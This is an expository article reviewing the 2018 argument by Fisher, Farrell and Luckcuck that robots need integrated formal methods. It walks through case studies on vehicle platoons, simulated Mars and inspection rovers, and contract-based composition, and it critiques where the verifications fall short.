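# Michael Fisher, Marie Farrell and Matt Luckcuck on combining formal methods to verify robots

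## The 2018 argument that robots need several formal methods

A formal method is a mathematically defined way of specifying a system or checking that it meets its specification. Computer scientists have applied formal methods to robots for nuclear plants, orbit and public roads, where a software fault can injure people or destroy the robot. Most of these methods suit one kind of behaviour, such as timing, probability or the logic of a decision. In 2018 Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, argued in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that a robot has too many kinds of behaviour for any one method. They wrote that in robotics "only integrated formal methods will suffice". Researchers use this term for two or more formal methods used together, with some connection between their models or results.

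Fisher, Farrell and Luckcuck presented this short position paper at the 2018 International Conference on Integrated Formal Methods (iFM). Fisher now holds a Royal Academy of Engineering chair at the University of Manchester, Farrell is a research fellow there, and Luckcuck is an assistant professor at the University of Nottingham.

### One robot and four ways to check it

One example is a wheeled robot that patrols a store of nuclear waste barrels, carrying a camera and a radiation sensor. It has to keep a safe distance from high radiation and leave quickly if the level around it suddenly rises. The example combines two from *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021).

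Such a robot may well run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that splits a robot's software into separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. Luckcuck (2021) explains in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a node publishes data on named channels, and other nodes subscribe to the channels they need. One node might process camera images, another might read the radiation sensor, and another might drive the wheels. The agent, which could be a node of its own, makes the high-level decisions based on its beliefs (stored statements about the world) and its goals.

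Checking the rule about leaving requires stating it exactly, usually in temporal logic. The operator "always" (□) means "at every moment from now on", and "eventually" (◇) means "at some moment, now or later". The rule becomes □(high → ◇clear), which means that whenever the radiation is high, the robot is eventually clear of it. This formula sets no deadline, so a robot that leaves after a week satisfies it. Timed logics can add a deadline, as in ◇≤5 clear ("clear within five time units"), but not every tool can handle one.

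Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model or program for a violation of a property. A model checker could go through every combination of messages that the barrel robot's agent might receive, including cases that no tester would think of, and confirm that the agent never chooses a route into high radiation. But the number of states multiplies with every sensor value and message, until the search becomes intractable. Engineers call this state-space explosion, and they avoid it by simplifying the model. The result then holds for the simplified model. It also covers only the agent's choices and does not rule out the wheels slipping.

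Theorem proving uses logical deduction, usually with software help, to show that a property holds. It can handle infinitely many states, so one proof can cover every speed and position of a barrel. Luckcuck cites work by Mitsch and colleagues, who proved that a ground rover keeps clear of both stationary and moving obstacles. Their software did 85% of the proof steps automatically. Theorem proving takes longer to learn than model checking, and its results are hard to explain to a client or regulator who doesn't know the mathematics. A proof also depends on its assumptions, such as those about braking or sensing.

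In runtime verification, a monitor checks a running system's behaviour against a formal specification. This helps with the reality gap, the difference between the design-time model of the world and the world the robot encounters. The monitor checks only the run that happens, and it usually reports a violation after the event. Fisher and colleagues describe a partial remedy for ROS: a monitor that intercepts messages between nodes and drops those that violate the specification. No monitor can report a violation of a requirement with no deadline, such as "the robot eventually leaves the danger zone", because the robot might still leave later.

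The fourth technique is simulation-based testing, which is not a formal method. Engineers run the robot's software in a computer model of its body and surroundings, and with enough computing power they can try billions of randomly varied scenarios. Luckcuck cites a study in which even a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But the tests cover only a sample of the possible scenarios, and if the simulator's designers left out the way radiation slowly degrades a camera, no number of runs will reveal that problem.

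### The argument, and three ways to read it

Farrell and colleagues begin by classifying a typical robot as at once an embedded system (software inside a physical device), a real-time system (a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one), a hybrid system (discrete software steps alongside continuous motion), an adaptive system and an autonomous system. Specialists in each kind of system develop and verify it in their own ways, which are "often quite distinct". So anyone who wants to verify a whole robot and give a regulator evidence about it must combine techniques from several fields.

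That conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that no tool available in 2018 covered a whole robot, or that no tool ever could. It could also mean that a team must formally connect its separate results, so checking the agent and the timing separately is not enough to verify the robot.

The classification supports the modest claim about the tools of 2018, provided that the claim keeps the word "often", but it gives no reason to think that a single tool is impossible. One of the paper's own examples, KeYmaera, is a theorem prover for hybrid systems that handles both the discrete and the continuous behaviour of a navigating vehicle in one logic. If one tool can span two categories, the classification alone does not rule out a tool that spans four. The authors also do not need the stronger claim that a single tool is impossible. In their conference slides, they count two arrangements as integration: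 "loose", in which several formalisms cooperate, and "tight", which yields a single formalism. A fully successful tight integration would be a single method of the kind that the stronger claim rules out.

There is a separate reason to connect results: the designers of each layer of a robot assume that the layers below it behave correctly. Suppose a model checker shows that the barrel robot's agent orders a retreat as soon as it receives a high reading, and tests show that the radiation node publishes an accurate reading every thirty seconds. Both results are correct, but the robot can still sit in a dangerous field for half a minute, because the agent's model left out the delay between readings and nobody checked it. Fisher and colleagues later described a key challenge as ensuring that the verification of one component does not rest on unverified assumptions about another. This is a strong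 point, and it applies however good the tools are, even if a team uses the same tool to verify every node separately.

### Four challenges from robotics

Most of the paper concerns four difficulties that robots pose, beginning with the physical environment. Formal models of robots often ignore the surroundings, or treat them as static and known in advance. Farrell and colleagues cite Aniculaesei and colleagues, who used a model checker at design time to show that an autonomous vehicle keeps a safe distance from others, and then monitored the real surroundings for departures from the model. If another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the autonomous vehicle enters a safe-stop mode. This is a good argument for combining methods, since the monitor tests the assumption on which the design-time result depends.

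Certification and public trust are weaker reasons to use several formal methods. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a pilotless aircraft, whose controlling agent Webster and colleagues model-checked against the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules and recommendations for pilots. Model checking was the only formal method in that example. Farrell and colleagues mostly document a lack of advice in this area: developers had no guidelines for choosing a formal method, and regulators often hesitated to suggest one. Better guidance would help whether or not developers combined methods.

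For teams of robots, they imagine a nuclear plant in which a robotic arm examines debris while a mobile robot monitors and repairs the arm. The developers might specify one robot in Z, a notation based on set theory, and model-check the source code of the other. They might need another technique for the pair's joint behaviour. It was unclear how best to link these results, and in 2018 nobody had a general way to do it. Swarms of identical robots raise the older problem of state-space explosion. Researchers can reduce it by counting how many robots are in each state instead of tracking each one, but that works only while the robots all behave alike.

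The last challenge is a robot that reconfigures itself, for instance after a fault. The open questions were how to specify and analyse a configuration and how to compare two configurations of the same system. Weyns and Malek had used Z to describe and compare the possible arrangements of a system. These descriptions do not cover the agent's decision to switch between arrangements, and checking that decision requires something like a model checker for agent programs.

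### A swarm, a platoon and a satellite

The paper's direct evidence that single methods fall short comes from earlier projects. One came out of NASA's plans for swarms of small cooperating spacecraft. Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues evaluated several formal methods on one such mission concept, ANTS. Farrell and colleagues cite a comparison from Hinchey, Rash and colleagues' *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, which covered four methods: CSP and WSCCS, notations for communicating processes; Unity Logic, for reasoning about concurrent programs; and X-Machines, a kind of state machine with memory. The aim was to specify emergent behaviour, the behaviour of a whole swarm that arises from its members' programs. None of the four was sufficient alone, and a blend did best. This is evidence about those four notations and that one task, but it hardly suggests that a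 single method must always fail, since the remedy was itself an integrated method for swarms.

The vehicle platoon is the most informative case because *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) records the limits of its verification tool in detail. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join asks the leader, waits for a gap and changes lane, then switches to automatic control of its speed and later its steering. Kamali and colleagues wanted to check the agent code that runs in the vehicle, not just a model of it, because certification concerns the real program. They used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, and verified, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes that the leader has agreed.

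AJPF took around 12 hours to do this. It did not support deadlines, and the team judged it infeasible for a platoon of several agents. When they considered extra procedures for communication delays, the agent became so large that AJPF could not verify any property, so they left the procedures out. They used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks), to check timing. With a leader and three followers, Uppaal took less than three seconds to confirm, for example, that joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

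Kamali and colleagues then proved that the two sets of results add up. Write the system S as V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂: two vehicles V, their agents A and the communication C between them, all running in parallel. A prime marks a simplified version of a component, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Let φₐ be a property of the agents' decisions and φₜ a property of timing. Suppose that

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ and V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ (checked with AJPF), and
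- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ (checked with Uppaal).

Then S ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ: the whole system has both properties.

The agents can be verified separately because V′ and C′ allow more behaviour than the real components do. For example, "the message arrives within three seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives". Any property that holds in every run of this looser system also holds in every run of the stricter one. Timing can be verified separately because the agents compute fast enough for the team to treat their decisions as instantaneous, so a simple input-output automaton can replace each agent without changing the timing. The split also requires that no single requirement combine an agent's reasoning with timing, as "the agent believes that it will finish within five seconds" would.

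This theorem is a practical example of connecting results formally. Its weakness is the link between model and code. The team built the Uppaal models by hand, extracted temporal formulas from them and verified those formulas on the agent code. This ties the model to the code less tightly than the automatic translation they planned for later. They also left the vehicles' control systems to standard control theory, so the two model checkers together did not cover a whole vehicle.

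The same paper says that one could, in principle, express every requirement in a single logic of time, belief and intention, and build a model checker for it. The researchers did not do this for practical reasons: they wanted to check the actual agent program, they lacked detailed implementations of the other components, and AJPF was slow.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), a follow-up by Kamali, Linker and Fisher, added spatial reasoning. It gives each vehicle a "reservation", the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, and a "claim", which marks a stretch it would like to move into, much as a turn signal does. The team used an existing proof in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that no two reservations ever overlap. The proof assumes that vehicles keep their distance front and back, and that none turns a claim into a reservation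 while a collision is possible. Since the structure of the agent code had not changed, the team did not have to repeat the AJPF runs. They call verification of a whole system "often infeasible", which is again a point about the effort required. They compare their approach with that of Müller and colleagues, who verify the components of hybrid systems within a single formalism, using KeYmaera's successor KeYmaera X. The main advantage they claim is flexibility, since they can bring in a new formalism for each new aspect.

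In *Formal Development and Assessment of a Reconfigurable On-board Satellite System*, Tarasyuk, Pereverzeva and colleagues (2012) studied a satellite too small and light to carry many spare parts, which must therefore reorganise its equipment after a failure. They derived the architecture in Event-B, refining an abstract specification step by step and proving that each step preserved it. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to assess performance and reliability, including the probability that components keep working. The division of labour is sensible, but the study shows that the two methods are useful together more than it shows that either is inadequate alone. A satellite's on-board equipment also operates in a much more predictable environment than a robot among people or rubble.

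Farrell and colleagues called their examples of integration "bespoke" and knew of no general framework for robots. They had found none in their own literature survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, a separate group at York, also saw robots as an opportunity for integration, though they gave equal attention to the threats to its adoption.

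### Can theorem proving reach the code?

The argument for combining methods rests partly on a comparison of model checking and theorem proving. Model checking finds bugs quickly but suffers from state-space explosion. Theorem proving avoids this problem, but Farrell and colleagues write that it cannot work directly on implemented code, whereas model checking can. If so, a team that wants to verify large systems and also check the implemented code directly would need both techniques.

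This was already wrong as a general statement in 2018. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof, in Isabelle/HOL, that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. The prover worked on a mathematical translation of the C code, and the proof assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. But a model checker for programs also relies on an account of what the programming language means, and its users trust their hardware too. The real difference is labour, since the seL4 proof took years of expert work for under ten thousand lines of C, while a model checker runs by itself once someone has set it up.

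A robotics example would be stronger evidence, but the closest one covers only a model of an algorithm. Luckcuck describes how Farrell and others used Dafny, a program verifier that passes its proofs to an automated theorem prover, to verify three safety properties in a model of a grasping algorithm for a robotic arm that collects orbital debris. The argument for pairing the two techniques still holds as an argument about effort, but it doesn't show that one technique could never do the work of both.

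### Robotics as a test bed

The "Opportunity" in the 2018 paper's subtitle, "Necessity meets Opportunity", is for researchers who study how to integrate formal methods. Farrell and colleagues write that, until then, researchers had mostly addressed the problems of integration through theoretical frameworks, small case studies and prototype tools. Robots offered them large, practical systems where a method's weaknesses would be apparent. Formal-methods researchers would have to supply tools that robot developers can use, and developers would have to build robots from standard, modular parts that suit those tools.

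They proposed to start with ROS because it already divides a robot into nodes. Developers would write down what must hold before and after each node acts, or the assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, in whatever logic suits that node. They could then verify each node differently, using statistical analysis for a component that learns, testing for the vision system, and model checking for the decision-maker. A common framework would translate between the formalisms or relate them to one another.

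In 2018 that framework was only a proposal. The group later tried different techniques on the nodes of a simulated Curiosity rover and developed contracts between nodes, which Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*. The proposal also depends on programmers dividing a robot the way verifiers would like to divide it. Fisher and colleagues conceded in 2021 that a node will not always be a self-contained module that one technique can handle.

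## Case studies on simulated rovers

The Liverpool group tried out its proposal on a simulation of Curiosity, the rover that has been exploring Mars since 2012. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave the simulated rover an agent to make its decisions. A message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that made its own decisions could work much faster than one that waited for instructions. They checked different parts of the system with different techniques, which they call heterogeneous verification.

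### The simulated Curiosity

The simulated Curiosity rover runs on ROS instead of NASA's flight software. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues note in *Verification for space robotics* that the real rover doesn't use ROS. The Construct, a website that teaches ROS, built the simulated version from data and 3D models that NASA had made public, and it runs in Gazebo, a 3D physics simulator. The simulation leaves out AEGIS, which chooses targets for a spectrometer and was the only autonomous component in the original mission. The study is therefore evidence about a way of verifying robots, but not about the safety of the rover on Mars.

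The rover has a map from the start. It begins at a waypoint called o and then patrols A, B and C in turn. If a waypoint has high radiation, the rover should skip it until the level falls. It needs its arm and mast open to collect data, but opening them in high wind is unsafe. Cardoso and colleagues assumed that the rover always had enough power and did not model its battery.

In The Construct's version, a person drove the rover by remote control. Cardoso and colleagues replaced the driver with the agent and rewrote the controls for the wheels, arm and mast as three pairs of nodes. In each pair, a client passes the agent's command to a server, which operates the hardware. The agent gets feedback while a command runs and can cancel it partway through.

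### Four checks on a move to waypoint A

The agent is written in Gwendolen, a programming language based on beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent's beliefs may be wrong, its desires are the states it aims to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has chosen to get there. A Gwendolen agent repeatedly collects perceptions, updates its beliefs, picks a plan whose conditions match them and carries out the next step.

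The team checked this program with AJPF, the model checker that Kamali and colleagues had used on the vehicle platoon. Gwendolen programs run in an interpreter written in Java. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that AJPF runs the interpreter on a special Java virtual machine, which can back up and explore the alternatives at each point. For a move to waypoint A, the property is

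□(A_rover move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇B_rover at(A)).

Here A_rover means that the agent performs an action, and B_rover means that it believes something. The formula means that whenever the agent performs the action of moving to A, it eventually believes that it is at A. AJPF does not allow variables in its properties, so the team repeated the formula for B and C.

The proof only establishes what the agent believes. If the wheels spin in loose sand and the software counts the turns as progress, the agent can believe that it is at A while the rover is somewhere else. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) prints in full a related version of the program. There, the agent adds the belief that it is patrolling B just before it orders the wheels forward, so the belief doesn't depend on whether the rover then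 moves.

Before sending the rover to A, the agent needs to know whether conditions there are safe. The team modelled this step in Dafny, the program verifier that Farrell and others used for the debris-grasping arm. A Dafny programmer attaches conditions to each piece of code, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always meets them. One condition is that the agent selects no actions until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready. Another concerns the method that classifies the environment at a waypoint:

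`windspeed < 5 && radiation < 5 ==> e == Fine`

If wind and radiation are both below 5 (the paper gives no units), the method returns "Fine". But this condition doesn't restrict the result when either reading is 5 or more, so a method that returned "Fine" in high wind would also satisfy it. The team also proved that the rover is never at B while the environment there counts as "Radiation". This shows that the rover avoids radiation at B only if the method returns "Radiation" when it should, which the conditions printed in the paper do not guarantee. One more line, requiring a result other than "Fine" whenever a reading reaches 5, would rule out a wrong "Fine". The Dafny proof also covers a separate model of the agent's decisions, not the Gwendolen program that drives the rover.

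Once the agent has ordered the move, the command has to reach the wheels. AJPF can check only agent programs, so the team described the clients and servers in CSP, the notation for communicating processes, and checked them with FDR4, a model checker for CSP. They checked that a goal sent by a client starts running on the correct server, that the client eventually receives a result, and that the result gets back to the agent. Their printed example is for the arm:

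send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP

The client sends a goal, the arm server executes it, and the process ends. Cardoso and colleagues present this process as the check that a result comes back, but it contains no event for a result. It looks closer to the check that the goal reaches the correct server.

For the move to A, these properties mean that the wheels receive the command and that the agent eventually receives a result. The rover may still not arrive, since a ROS server can also return a result to report that it has aborted the move. FDR4 checks the properties on a CSP model based on the ROS code, and it would not detect a mismatch between the model and the code.

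The last check runs during the simulation. ROSMonitoring, a tool for runtime verification in ROS, places monitors between nodes so that messages must pass through them. The team used it to check that wind and radiation readings are never negative, and that the environment counts as "Fine" when both are below 5. The monitor thus tests whether the running system classifies readings as the Dafny model does. The printed part of the monitor's specification uses "up to 4" where the Dafny condition has "less than 5", and these agree only if the readings are whole numbers. The live data is also simulated. *Verification for space robotics* lists weather sensors among the parts that the simulated rover lacks, so the wind readings were presumably made up.

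Because the monitor is based on the Dafny condition, it has the same gap. As the paper describes it, the monitor would also accept "Fine" in a gale. Cardoso and colleagues fairly present basing the monitor on the condition as a good use of the formal models, because the models help engineers decide what to monitor. But a monitor derived from a model is unlikely to catch something the modeller forgot.

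The four checks fit together along the route to A. Dafny and the monitor cover the reading of conditions there, AJPF covers the agent's decision, and FDR4 covers sending the command to the wheels and returning the result. AJPF then covers the agent again, up to its belief that it has arrived. That belief depends on some message about the move reaching the agent, which is roughly what the CSP check in FDR4 establishes. But the team did not state this as an assumption of one proof and a conclusion of the other, and no printed property covers the code that turns a result into the belief "at A". The checks also leave out the path planner and the motion of the wheels. Gazebo tracks the rover's true position, so another monitor could have compared it with the agent's belief.

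### How much the Curiosity study shows

The study is good evidence that verification can be divided among different tools, since a team of five applied four quite different ones to one ROS system and obtained a result from each. It is much weaker evidence that this division is necessary, or even that it saves work. Cardoso and colleagues say they wanted to streamline verification by choosing a suitable technique for each component, but they report no verification times or comparison with a single technique, and they do not report finding any faults.

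They give one argument that combining tools was necessary, which is that AJPF would generally not work on message passing. This rules out using AJPF alone but not CSP alone, since someone could also write a simplified model of the agent in CSP, though they would then no longer be checking the actual program. They also write that other tools could have suited the same components. They say that formal verification of C++ and Python code was not feasible at the time, so they monitored the running system. That is too strong as a general statement, since Marco Eilers and Peter Müller had published Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, in 2018, although using it on a whole ROS system would have been a large project.

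An earlier NASA experiment suggests what a proper comparison would involve. For *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues planted errors in the software of a prototype Mars rover and compared how well static analysis (examining code without running it), runtime analysis, model checking and traditional testing found them. Nobody seems to have tried a similar experiment on the simulated Curiosity, which could give one team all four tools and another team only one.

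Cardoso and colleagues also left it to future work to link their results. The Curiosity study consists of separate verifications with one informal link, from the Dafny model to the monitor, so it falls short of the framework for relating different formalisms called for in the 2018 position paper.

### A model checker that needs a monitor

Ferrando, Cardoso, Fisher and colleagues linked the methods more tightly on a related simulation with waypoints A to D. They started from a problem with the model checker AJPF. It cannot include Mars itself, so it needs a model of what the agent might perceive. The most cautious model allows any combination of perceptions at any moment, including a mast that is both open and closed. With this model, AJPF ran out of memory and crashed.

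The team then wrote down constraints. For example, the mast is never both open and closed, and if the agent orders the mast to open, it comes to believe the mast is open. With these constraints, AJPF took 51 seconds and 10,438 states to verify that if the agent believes it is patrolling A with the mast open and the arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling B with the mast closed and the arm open.

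But a constraint can be false, as the one about opening the mast would be if a motor jammed. So the team's software compiles the same constraints into a monitor, which raises an error if the running system violates any of them.

Their other example is an autonomous cruise control. They verified a version of the agent on the assumption that the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe. In a simulator, they could make the car crash by violating this assumption. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which signalled to the system that the proof no longer applied but did not stop the car.

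This is a better argument for combining methods than the four separate checks on Curiosity. AJPF could not finish without the constraints, and it could not check whether they would hold in the world. A monitor alone would have checked only the runs that happened. The constraints were needed for one model checker on a computer with 16 GB of memory, and a more efficient tool might not need all of them. But it would still need some model of the surroundings, and the real surroundings could differ from that model.

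### A rover on a grid

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), a study by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues with NASA's Ames Research Center, comes closest to testing whether one method is enough. The team invented an inspection rover for an indoor square grid of known size. An infrared component finds cells that are hotter than expected. One agent picks the hottest unvisited cell, or the charging station if the battery is too low. A planner works out routes that avoid obstacles, and a second agent picks the shortest. The team modelled the rover in Simulink, an engineering tool for designing and simulating systems, instead of ROS, and did not build a full implementation.

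They began with a hazard analysis, which produced 25 hazards and three main requirements:

- R1: the battery never runs flat.
- R2: the rover never hits an obstacle.
- R3: the rover visits every heat point that it can reach.

Including the more detailed requirements under these, there were 28. The team wrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. R1 became "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". Seven requirements needed statements about every cell or every route, which FRET could not express directly, so the team used placeholders and filled them in later. They found that even simple-looking requirements raised many questions when they had to state them exactly.

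A second NASA tool, CoCoSim, translated the Simulink model into a form that the model checker Kind2 could handle. Kind2 then tried to derive the main requirements from contracts, which state what each component may assume and must guarantee. Bourbouh and colleagues' poster gives the times:

| Grid | R1 (battery) | R3 (heat points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.487 seconds | 0.487 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 2.395 seconds | 9.08 hours |
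| 5 × 5 | 4.298 seconds | no result after more than 2 days |

The paper gives "minutes" for R3 on the smallest grid. R1 was easy because it involved only two components, the battery monitor and the hardware interface. R3 involved a loop between the interface and the rover's decision-making component, which Kind2 had to unroll many times. The nine-hour wait for sixteen cells is an example of state-space explosion. Kind2 could not derive R2 on any grid because the team had no CoCoSim model of the vision system.

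Bourbouh and colleagues report checking the internals of only two components, the goal-choosing agent and the planner. They do not report checking those of the battery monitor or the interface, so their battery result, the proof of R1, holds only if the monitor and the interface meet their contracts.

The team verified the planner using Event-B, the stepwise refinement method that Tarasyuk and colleagues had used on the satellite. They proved, among other things, that no planned route contains an obstacle and that the chosen route is the shortest of those the planner has generated. Software found most of the proofs automatically, and the rest were fairly straightforward. The proofs apply to grids of any size.

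The Event-B model simplifies the planner. It represents a route as a set of cells, and a separate function ensures that the cells can form a path. A set can't record a second visit to the same cell, which doesn't affect shortest routes but would matter for a rover that has to double back. Looking back on the study in 2026, Luckcuck and colleagues wrote that this simplification meant "potentially sacrificing some accuracy for tractability".

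They also summarised the study as one in which Kind2 could not verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4, so Event-B proved them for every size. The 2021 paper also mentions properties that Event-B could verify but on which Kind2 would time out. But the time-outs it describes in detail concern properties that the team did not prove in Event-B. One is R3, and another is the requirement that the goal-choosing agent always picks the hottest unvisited cell, which Kind2 verified only up to 4 × 4. So although Event-B got past the size limit for the planner, nobody in this study proved that the rover visits every reachable heat point on a grid of 5 × 5 or larger.

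Even so, this study supports the case for several methods better than the Curiosity study does, because the team ran one tool until it failed and reported where. It gives strong evidence that Kind2 was not enough with this model of the rover. It is unclear whether Event-B alone would have been enough, since the team used it only for the planner. Event-B has no direct support for temporal logic, which would have made some of the requirements awkward to express, and its users have to build the models and finish some proofs by hand. Those are reasons of convenience and effort, much like those Kamali and colleagues gave for using two model checkers on the platoon.

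Bourbouh and colleagues joined their results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. This let them use tools that have no automatic translation between them, but they had to do much of the joining themselves, comparing the Simulink, Kind2 and Event-B models by hand where no automatic check existed. They describe much of this work as ad hoc. The choice of tools also affected the rover's design. For instance, the team replaced pairs of coordinates with single cell numbers because the tools handled those more easily.

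None of the formal tools could verify that the rover's record of its position matches its actual position, and Bourbouh and colleagues concluded that engineers would have to test this physically. The Curiosity study left the same gap between believing "at A" and being there. Bourbouh and colleagues suggested that requirements of this kind could at least become runtime monitors. The group has since run monitors on hardware, though for a different robot. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) paired Dafny with ROSMonitoring on the debris-grasping arm and ran the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed, where they could identify violations of the requirements.

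## Joining separate results through contracts

The Curiosity study produced four separate results but no way to combine them into one about the whole rover. The group had already begun to sketch a solution, in which each node has a contract stating its assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) set out the idea, and *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) added two rules for joining contracts. Luckcuck and colleagues then developed the idea into a full method, with its own contract language and tool, in their August 2026 paper in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*.

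In 1983, Cliff Jones proposed a way of using assumptions and guarantees for concurrent programs. Several tools already used contracts to verify systems in parts, but Cardoso and colleagues wrote that none of the tools they listed explicitly combined different verification techniques. They wanted to fill that gap.

### The rules for joining contracts

For a node with inputs i and outputs o, a contract has the form

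A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o).

Under a node's contract, if the inputs satisfy the assumption A, the outputs eventually satisfy the guarantee G. A and G are statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", which the group chose because it is relatively easy to learn. They used "eventually" because a node takes time to compute and they had no exact timings. They suggest developers could replace it with a real deadline later.

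Without a deadline, these contracts can show that one node sends what the next one needs, but not that it arrives in time. They would miss the thirty-second delay between the barrel robot's radiation readings.

The simplest rule joins two nodes in sequence. It has four premises:

- A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₁(o₁), the first node's contract
- A₂(i₂) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂), the second node's contract
- o₁ = i₂, so the first node's output is the second node's input
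- G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂), so the first guarantee is enough for the second assumption

The conclusion is A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂). Suppose A₁ holds now. By the first contract, G₁ holds at some moment t₁, now or later. The last two premises then give A₂ at t₁, and the second contract gives G₂ at some moment t₂, no earlier than t₁. So G₂ eventually holds. The argument needs the second contract and the link between the nodes to hold at every moment, not just at the start, and this requirement is missing from the printed rule. The same reasoning extends to a chain of any length.

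Cardoso and colleagues applied this rule twice to a rover with an obstacle detector, a route planner and an agent. They concluded that if the detector gets valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest path to the goal. But the agent's contract guarantees only that it picks the shortest of the planner's routes. Every contract still holds if the planner misses a shorter one.

A second rule covers a node that feeds several others. If the node's guarantee implies each of their assumptions, each of their guarantees eventually holds, though perhaps at different times.

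Joining several inputs is harder. Suppose the agent needs both a report that the rover has arrived, p, and a radiation status, q. The other nodes' contracts give ◇p and ◇q, but these do not imply ◇(p ∧ q). The arrival report could come and go before the radiation status appears, so that the agent never has both at once. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore assume that outputs persist once a node has produced them. Then p holds from some moment onwards, q holds from some moment onwards, and both hold from the later of the two:

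◇□p ∧ ◇□q ⇒ ◇(p ∧ q).

Taken literally, this assumption is false for a moving robot, because "at waypoint 4" stops being true when the rover leaves for waypoint 5. It would be enough for each output to last until the others arrive, and a programmer could arrange that by storing the latest message on each channel. But stored messages go out of date, so the agent might combine its arrival at waypoint 5 with the radiation status from waypoint 4. The team left removing the assumption to future work.

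### Five steps, a language and a tool

The full method has five steps, the last two of which can run in parallel:

1. Draw a model of the system's nodes and connections. The developers can merge related nodes and leave out those from well-tested libraries.
2. Write a contract for each node.
3. Use the rules to derive properties of the whole system.
4. (4a) Check that each node meets its contract, using whichever technique suits it.
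5. (4b) Generate monitors that check the guarantees while the robot runs.

People carry out the first three steps by hand. For the second, Luckcuck and colleagues designed the ROS Contract Language (RCL), a plain-text notation for listing a node's inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees. It also records which ROS channel carries each input and output, which links the logic to the program.

Their tool, VANDA, reads an RCL file and generates the monitors for ROSMonitoring. It rewrites "if a then b" as "not a, or b", which the monitor checks repeatedly as messages arrive. VANDA has to drop the word "eventually" so that the monitor can report violations, and this makes the monitor stricter than the contract.

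### Inspecting a nuclear store

The main example is a Jackal, a small wheeled rover, in a Gazebo simulation of a nuclear waste store. It has to inspect 12 waypoints and return to the entrance if it finds dangerous radiation. Luckcuck and colleagues reduced its many ROS nodes to three and added the agent, which runs outside ROS, as a fourth.

| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | How the team checked it |
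|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | nothing | there is exactly one estimated position | code review |
| Navigation | there is exactly one estimated position | it reports arrival at a point exactly when the agent has ordered a move there and the estimated position is there | 47 simulation runs |
| Agent | the radiation status is green, orange or red | it inspects each waypoint it reaches and moves to the next, but returns to the entrance if the status is orange or red or no waypoints remain | model checking with AJPF |
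| Radiation sensor | the reading is not negative | when told to inspect, it marks the waypoint as inspected and classifies the reading as green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 or more) | proof by hand |

The printed derivation joins the navigation and radiation nodes to the agent. Its key premise is that their guarantees imply the agent's assumption that the status is green, orange or red. This premise is true by definition, as acknowledged in the paper, because the contract language allows the status no other values. A sensor node that classified every reading as green would pass the same check.

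From this, the team derived that if the rover has one estimated position and a valid radiation reading, the agent's guarantee eventually holds. They take this to show that the agent depends on the other two nodes working correctly, but it doesn't, because the derivation makes no real use of what those nodes guarantee. A stronger assumption, such as that the status describes the rover's current waypoint, would have given the team something to check with the rule.

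The contracts also do not guarantee that the rover reaches any waypoint. A Jackal with jammed wheels satisfies the navigation contract as long as it never reports arriving. The agent's guarantees about a waypoint apply only once the rover is there, and if a move fails, the agent program only prints "Failure". Yet one of the team's four requirements is that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint or ends the mission because of high radiation.

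The first requirement and the agent's contract also use different thresholds for high radiation. The requirement is to inspect each waypoint unless its radiation is high, defined as red. Under the contract, the rover turns back at orange too. A reading of 150 at waypoint 3 would end the mission, even if waypoints 4 to 12 were safe. Turning back early may be the better design, but then the requirement should include it. Luckcuck and colleagues write that the contract "directly supports" this requirement. The rules could not reveal the mistake, because a person has to compare the derived properties with the requirements.

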